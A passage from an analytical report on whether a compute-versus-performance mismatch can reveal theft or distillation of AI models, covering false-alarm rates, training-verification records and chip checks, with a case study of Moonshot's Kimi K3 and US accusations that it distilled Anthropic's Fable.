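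The false-alarm rate of one in five follows from the margin of 5.5 if the analyst raises the alarm at an unexplained factor of 2.4. The hypothetical rival's factor of 1.4 or 2.1 wouldn't trigger it. If theft typically reduced the compute thieves needed by a factor of 2.4, half of them would trigger it. Waiting for a factor of 5.5 would cut false alarms to 5%, but the test would then catch only 21% of thieves, and an alarm would mean an 18% chance of theft. More accurate estimates would help more than a higher threshold. If the combined margin were 2.5, an alarm at 2.4 would mean a 31% chance of theft.

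These figures cover all developers at or above the alarm level, including some far above it, so a developer exactly at 2.4 deserves less suspicion. On the same assumptions, a thief is only about 1.4 times as likely as an honest developer to have exactly that factor, which raises the probability of theft from 5% to 7%.

Other evidence can be much stronger than a mismatch. Suppose one thief in ten left the victim's unpublished constants in its model, and one honest developer in 10,000 would match them by chance. A match would then raise the probability of theft from 5% to 98%.

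A 12% chance of theft may justify asking questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, suggests that an inspector with ambiguous findings under a future treaty could ask for clarification, then investigate the site more closely, and demand a pause in computing only in extreme cases. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft, according to CNN. Sanctions need a higher standard of proof, because if officials imposed them on every developer with a 12% chance of having stolen weights or methods, nearly nine out of ten would be innocent.

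### Who gets examined

Analysts look most closely at developers whose models surprise them, and those are more likely to be the ones for which the errors all happened to point the same way. Among 20 honest developers with a margin of 5.5, the most suspicious would typically show an unexplained factor of about 6.6 from errors alone. An analyst who studied only that developer would see a factor that just one honest developer in 30 should exceed, and might forget that it was the largest of 20.

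The test also misses thieves with plenty of chips. If a company with as much compute as OpenAI stole OpenAI's methods and matched its performance, there would be no mismatch. A normal result therefore doesn't rule out theft, and with the inputs used above, it lowers the probability only from 5% to about 3%.

Developers can hide a real mismatch or create a false one. A thief could hide a mismatch by claiming to have trained on more text than it did. A developer with smuggled chips has a reason to understate its compute, which could make a mismatch appear where there is none. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), an unnamed official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwell chips also expected it to remove technical signs of American chips. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources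 say* adds that DeepSeek planned to say it had used Huawei chips. Both reports rely on the same official, so they don't confirm each other.

If the official is right, an analyst who believed DeepSeek would mistake Nvidia's B200s for Huawei's 910Cs and underestimate the compute by almost a factor of four, even with the correct number of chips. The mismatch would look like a sign of a stolen model, although the actual offence was smuggling.

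### Testing developers nobody suspects

Analysts could measure the false alarm rate by applying the same test to developers whom nobody suspects of theft and counting how often it flags them.

Epoch AI's figures for models discussed earlier make a small test possible. Each model below scored about as well as the older model it is compared with, or better. The last column adjusts for sixfold yearly progress in methods between the two releases.

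| Model | Compared with | Raw shortfall | Unexplained factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4, one month older | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six months older | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three months older | 8.3 | 5.3 |

All three models trigger an alarm set at 2.4, and OpenAI's GPT-5 looks more suspicious than DeepSeek's R1. The three pairs are hand-picked and some of the compute figures are speculative, so we can't estimate a false alarm rate from them. But they show that an alarm for DeepSeek is weak evidence of theft until most of the developers nobody suspects have passed the same test.

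A proper trial would set the rule for choosing the comparison model before testing began and include every developer with usable figures. The result would still be imprecise. If the test raised an alarm for four of 20 unsuspected developers, the true rate of such alarms could be anywhere from 7 to 40%. With the other inputs unchanged, the chance of theft after an alarm would be between 6 and 27%. The trial should also include Chinese developers with no sign of theft, such as any whose accounts and published methods fully explain their results. Testing only American companies would risk repeating the mistake about Soviet geology.

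Analysts can't use the same approach to measure how often thieves show a mismatch. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* proposes testing Bayesian analysis on past crises, using only evidence that was available before the outcome was known. A similar test for AI theft would need enough past cases with known outcomes, and there are hardly any.

### Records that would sharpen the estimate

Training logs, intermediate checkpoints and verified chip inventories could replace some of these guesses with evidence, but outsiders would first need a reason to trust that evidence.

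A digital signature is the simplest safeguard for a log. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists claims that a developer could sign and attach to a finished model, including the type of chip, the start and end times, the data used and a checksum of the log. The signature shows that the claims belong to this model and that nobody has changed them since they were signed, but it doesn't show that they were true.

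Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers already save during training, are harder to fake. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed using them to check a developer's account of a training run. A checker loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data the developer says came next and sees whether the result matches the following checkpoint. The checker repeats only parts of the run, because repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. A thief who had copied only the finished weights would have to fabricate earlier checkpoints and training data that could plausibly have produced them.

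In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that keeps such a record automatically. After each model update, it stores a short fingerprint of the parameters and of the data used. It links each entry to the one before, so the developer can't rewrite an earlier entry without breaking the chain. It also checks about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, by repeating them. If a developer slipped in 300 false updates, these checks alone would catch at least one about 95% of the time.

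A checker could use this record to answer several questions that a mismatch raises. The checker receives the model's starting weights, so they would see if the run began from a stolen model. The number of updates shows how much compute the run used. The checker can also ask whether a particular text was in the training data, which would let a company look for its own model's answers.

The system is far from ready for a frontier model. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, a small fraction of DeepSeek-V3's size. It also relies on the developer being unable to tamper with disguised software that signs the entries. Using the system made training the largest test model take up to 19% longer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal for monitoring training, argued that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily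 than one of 20%.

Repeating an update exactly is difficult too. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. *OVIG* (2026) therefore accepts small differences and looks for ones too large to come from rounding. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tried selective checks on a 7-billion-parameter model, but only for fine-tuning that changed a small set of added parameters. Its checker picked ten steps, passed seven and stopped at the eighth.

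Developers may refuse to show outsiders their data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could help. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that some of these proofs cover every step of training, while others show only that a finished model reaches a claimed result on inputs an auditor chose. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses the second kind. Such proofs take less computation but can't expose stolen weights, because a stolen model would reach the claimed result too. Proofs of every step would be more informative, but Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

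Chip inventories could be available sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce these checks in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a register that owners would have to update with every sale. Neither would list chips that smugglers had already moved. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring a data centre's power use and checking whether the declared training runs account for all of it. This could expose an undeclared run in a known data centre, but not a hidden data centre. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet, so they consider whistleblowers and staff interviews the easiest methods to start with.

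Records from the suspected developer alone could reduce the combined margin to 4.7 at best, because the other two errors would remain. Records from many developers would reduce those errors too, since analysts could measure how much performance honest companies get from a known amount of compute. Reproducing a developer's methods would also help. The University of Virginia assessment says that American researchers could buy H800s, rebuild DeepSeek's software and test the claimed 45-fold training speedup, but that this would be slow and expensive.

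Such records help only if the developer under suspicion kept them during training and is willing to share them. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. But no agreement obliges AI developers to cooperate, and an honest developer might refuse to protect its methods from the rival that accused it.

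## Kimi K3 as a test of the inference

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an unusually good test case. Anyone can download the model, several organisations have measured its performance, and a senior American official has accused its developer of both distillation and using restricted chips. The main events took place within seven weeks in 2026:

- On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which the US government soon withdrew over security concerns.
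- On 1 July Fable 5 became available again.
- On 16 July Moonshot announced K3 and opened a preview to users.
- On 22 July White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and using restricted Nvidia chips.
- On 27 July Moonshot released K3's weights and a 47-page technical report.

### The accusation and the replies

Kratsios made both claims in a post on X. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a repost of an article from The Next Web, adds that he described an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection while distilling American models. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, which are restricted Nvidia Blackwell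 chips, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

The word "likely" suggests that Kratsios was more certain that Moonshot had the chips than of how it used them. The quoted parts of his post don't include the number of chips or requests to Fable, so outsiders can't tell how much either would have helped.

A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded", as AsiaOne reported, and Moonshot did not immediately respond. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios, according to the original Next Web article, Stan's *White House* (2026), but Nvidia sells the chips in question. Anthropic would be the best witness because it can see who sends requests to Fable. Its policy executive Sarah Heck said that Chinese theft of American models creates serious risks to national security. Her statement supports the government's general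 complaint but doesn't confirm that Anthropic saw Moonshot distilling Fable.

### How large the training run was

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, about 3.2 times as many as K2 uses. Outsiders don't have to trust Moonshot for these numbers, because *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design, gives the same figures based on the configuration file released with the weights.

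Neither the abstract of Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), nor the detailed third-party notes in Diogenes / Oratis's *Kimi K3* give the number of training tokens. The table therefore applies the 6NT formula to three assumed token counts. The last column shows how many H100s could finish the run in 90 days at 30% of peak speed.

| Assumption | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days |
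|---|---|---|---|
| As many tokens as K2 | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 4,200 |
| As many as K2 and K2.5 together | 30.5 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 8,200 |
| As many per active parameter as K2 | 49 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 | 13,400 |

The middle row is the most reasonable guess. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), so it had a collection of roughly that size by January. Training a much larger model on far less data would be odd. The ratio in the bottom row is a poor guide because developers choose very different ratios. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with about 3 billion active parameters whose general pre-training used 17.5 trillion tokens, or about 5,800 per active parameter, compared with 475 for K2.

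All three estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which seems to have been extensive. Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of the model, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into a single model. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines where a model can practise tasks) across training and evaluation.

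### How good K3 is

K3 did best on tests of programming and agent tasks. In blind comparisons run by the evaluation company Arena, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building what users see on a web page), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On the Artificial Analysis index, it scored 57.1, behind Fable 5 (59.9) and GPT-5.6 Sol (58.9) but ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (55.7). The next-best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51.1, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

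Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded from results like these that China had caught up. He wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

K3 looks less impressive on other measurements. thezvi's newsletter article *On Kimi K3* notes that K3's unofficial score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index is exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. After discounting for K3's tendency to do better on benchmarks than in practice, thezvi wasn't sure the model was much better than expected for a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

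K3 was furthest behind in cyber skills. The American and British testing institutes used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The leading American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it relies on this one benchmark.

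### What Moonshot's efficiency claim explains

Moonshot says K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. That gain is smaller than the threefold yearly improvement estimated for 2012 to 2023. A developer inventing efficiency gains to cover up a theft would probably have claimed more.

Outsiders can examine much of the claimed gain because Moonshot published the methods behind it. In most language models, each layer receives a running total of the earlier layers' outputs, which dilutes the contribution of any one layer. K3 uses Attention Residuals, which let a layer vary how much it takes from different groups of earlier layers. SemiAnalysis puts the saving in compute at a factor of 1.25 (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026, *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that a model with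 Attention Residuals matched a standard one with 20% less training compute, which is the same saving.

If the savings multiply, the other changes have to account for a factor of 2. Three quarters of K3's attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. This saves the most compute on very long texts. K3 also has 896 experts, up from 384 in K2, and uses 16 of them per token instead of eight. The ratio of total to active experts rose only from 48 to 56, so the added sparsity alone probably saved little. Moonshot also credits better training recipes and data, which are harder for outsiders to check.

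AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base uses both Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Its developers presumably thought the methods worked, but their choice doesn't confirm the figure of 2.5.

An analyst shouldn't divide the gap between K3 and an American model by 2.5, because that figure compares K3 with K2, and American developers also improved their methods in the same year.

### The mismatch in numbers

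Anthropic doesn't publish Fable 5's training compute, so the comparison has to start from an older model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. K3 was about five months behind the frontier on the Epoch index, so American models reached its level around February 2026. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, it doubled between August and February, to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. K3's raw compute shortfall is then a factor of 14, 6.9 or 4.3, depending on which row of the table is right. Sixfold yearly progress in methods explains a factor of 2.1 over five months, leaving a factor of 6.5, 3.3 or 2.0 unexplained.

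The middle value, 3.3, exceeds the alarm threshold of 2.4 used in the previous section. But Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 is speculative and could be wrong by a factor of about 30. If the other errors are as large as assumed in that section, the combined margin of error is a factor of about 45. The true value could then be anywhere from 0.07 to 150, and an honest developer would show a value of at least 3.3 about 30% of the time.

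The answer also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Using the lag of about a month and a half that scaling01 measured on the Artificial Analysis index raises the figure from 3.3 to 8.3. Starting from Grok 4 instead of GPT-5 would multiply the shortfall by more than eight, though few people would call Grok 4 a fair standard of efficiency.

Comparing K3 with Moonshot's previous model avoids the guess about American compute. K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch index in January, and K3 scored about 7.5 points higher six months later. The American frontier gains about 7 points in the same time. On the middle estimate, K3 used more than three times as much compute as K2.5, while frontier compute would have doubled. Moonshot kept pace with the frontier while increasing its compute faster, which is hardly a sign of theft. The comparison can't rule out that K2.5 had already benefited from distillation,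 which Anthropic accused Moonshot of in February.

### Why stolen weights are unlikely

K3 does not look like a stolen finished model. Moonshot published K3's weights, so Anthropic could check whether they came from Fable. Moonshot also has a long record of earlier models. In November 2025, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. A month earlier, Moonshot had tested Kimi Delta Attention in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model.

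It is also implausible that Moonshot built K3 on an open base model without disclosing it. K3 is nearly twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, as scaling01 notes, and by far the largest open-weight model, so there was no open model of similar size to start from. Moonshot did borrow methods from DeepSeek, including its compressed attention, but DeepSeek had published them for others to use.

### Whether Fable could have taught K3 in time

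Some observers doubted that Moonshot could have distilled Fable on a large scale in the 15 days between 1 July and K3's release, according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？ 米高官が主張* (2026). Nathan Lambert, the machine-learning researcher Elie Bakouch and the policy analyst Dean Ball were among those who questioned the accusation.

The count of fifteen days is slightly too short, because Fable was also available for a time after its launch on 9 June. Moonshot had at most 37 days between that launch and its own preview on 16 July. The eleven days between the preview and the release of the weights add little, since most of the scores Moonshot published with the weights are identical to those it published on 16 July.

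Collecting a model's answers and training on them can be quick. Moonshot could have collected 4 billion tokens from Fable in 15 days, as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, with about 27,000 exchanges a day of 10,000 tokens each. Training K3 on those tokens once would take less than three hours on 1,000 H100s. The short window is therefore only weak evidence against Moonshot having distilled Fable at all.

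The timing of K3's pre-training is strong evidence that Fable was not the main reason for K3's performance. Moonshot must have started pre-training well before Fable came out, because pre-training K3 on 30.5 trillion tokens in 37 days would have required about 20,000 H100s and left no time for post-training.

Most of the post-training probably also came too early to draw on Fable. According to the notes by Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot first trained K3 on written examples, then used reinforcement learning to produce the nine specialised versions, and finally distilled those into one model. Fable's answers would have been most useful as examples in the first stage, but using them there would have left Moonshot only weeks to complete the later stages. It could more easily have added a small set of Fable's answers near the end, or used Fable to grade K3's attempts.

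Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising low-level chip code late in development. A capable version therefore existed some time before the launch, although the post gives no date. According to an unconfirmed claim, Moonshot was already testing K3 in the spring. If so, much of K3's ability must predate Fable.

K3's test results don't settle the question either. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and copying Fable's answers is unlikely to explain those wins. But some of the comparisons are unfair to Fable, because when it refused a request under its usage policy, the test software passed the task to the weaker Opus 4.8. K3 won SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, by 42 to 35, but 35% of Fable's tasks had gone to Opus, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

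The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at cyber tasks. This is plausible because a model can't learn to write attacks from the outputs of one that refuses to write them. On Moonshot's coding benchmark, which includes security tasks, Fable refused or handed over 14 of 80 tasks. However, a model whose developer had never trained it to write attacks would show the same weakness. GLM-5.2 did worse than K3 on the cyber tests, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because American agencies have accused its developer, Z.ai, of distillation too.

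A broader version of Kratsios's claim fits the dates better. He said the platform targeted American models in general, and in February Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Answers from those older models would have arrived in time for all of K3's post-training. An analyst can therefore doubt that Fable contributed much and still think it likely that K3 learned something from Claude.

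### How the two accusations compete

If Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand, it had more compute than outsiders had counted, and K3's performance is less surprising. Suppose an analyst had counted 2,000 H100s. In 90 days, they would complete about 4.6 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the middle estimate for K3. The analyst might conclude that Moonshot must have taken a shortcut. But a GB300 should train at least about as fast as a B200, which counts as 2.3 H100s. If Moonshot also had 3,000 GB300s, its total would be about 8,900 H100-equivalents, more than the 8,200 the run needed. The extra chips would then explain the whole gap, and the analyst would have no reason left to suspect distillation.

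That many chips would not be remarkable, since ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have twelve times as many B200s. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of compute, but a company can have a large training cluster abroad and still run out of capacity to serve its users.

The alleged hidden chips and distillation could both account for part of the unexplained factor of 3.3. That figure comes from counting operations rather than chips, so discovering a cluster in Thailand wouldn't change it. Hidden chips could still help explain it indirectly, by giving Moonshot more compute for experiments and reinforcement learning than its rivals assumed. Distillation could help explain it directly, by replacing some of that work.

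Both accusations could be true, since Moonshot could have trained K3 on GB300s and also used American models' answers in post-training. But anyone who believes the chip claim should treat the mismatch as weaker evidence of distillation, and would need separate evidence such as account records. Kratsios says the government has such information. If it resembles the records Anthropic described in February, it would be far stronger evidence than the compute figures.

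Moonshot's launch post and model card mention H20s and other chips used for tests, but don't say which chips were used to train K3. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), originally named Nvidia's H200 in one of these tests, but a later copy says only "NVIDIA Hopper GPUs". The change shows that Moonshot chose to be less specific about its hardware, but it isn't evidence for or against the use of GB300s.

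Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers and accessed chips in Thailand. Only acquiring the servers was clearly illegal at the time, because the rule on renting chips abroad did not come until November.

### Developments since July

On the day of the accusation, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he was considering sanctions and adding Moonshot to a trade blacklist. The September advisory on distillation also named Moonshot, but its reported totals cover six companies and don't show what went into K3. The State Department's October sanctions over the Linwei Ding case did not include Moonshot.

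A planned share listing may produce better evidence about Moonshot's compute. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by thezvi, Moonshot told investors after K3's success that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months. If it publishes accounts as detailed as those of MiniMax and Z.ai, they would show whether it could have paid for a training run of K3's size, though not necessarily whether the chips were in Thailand.
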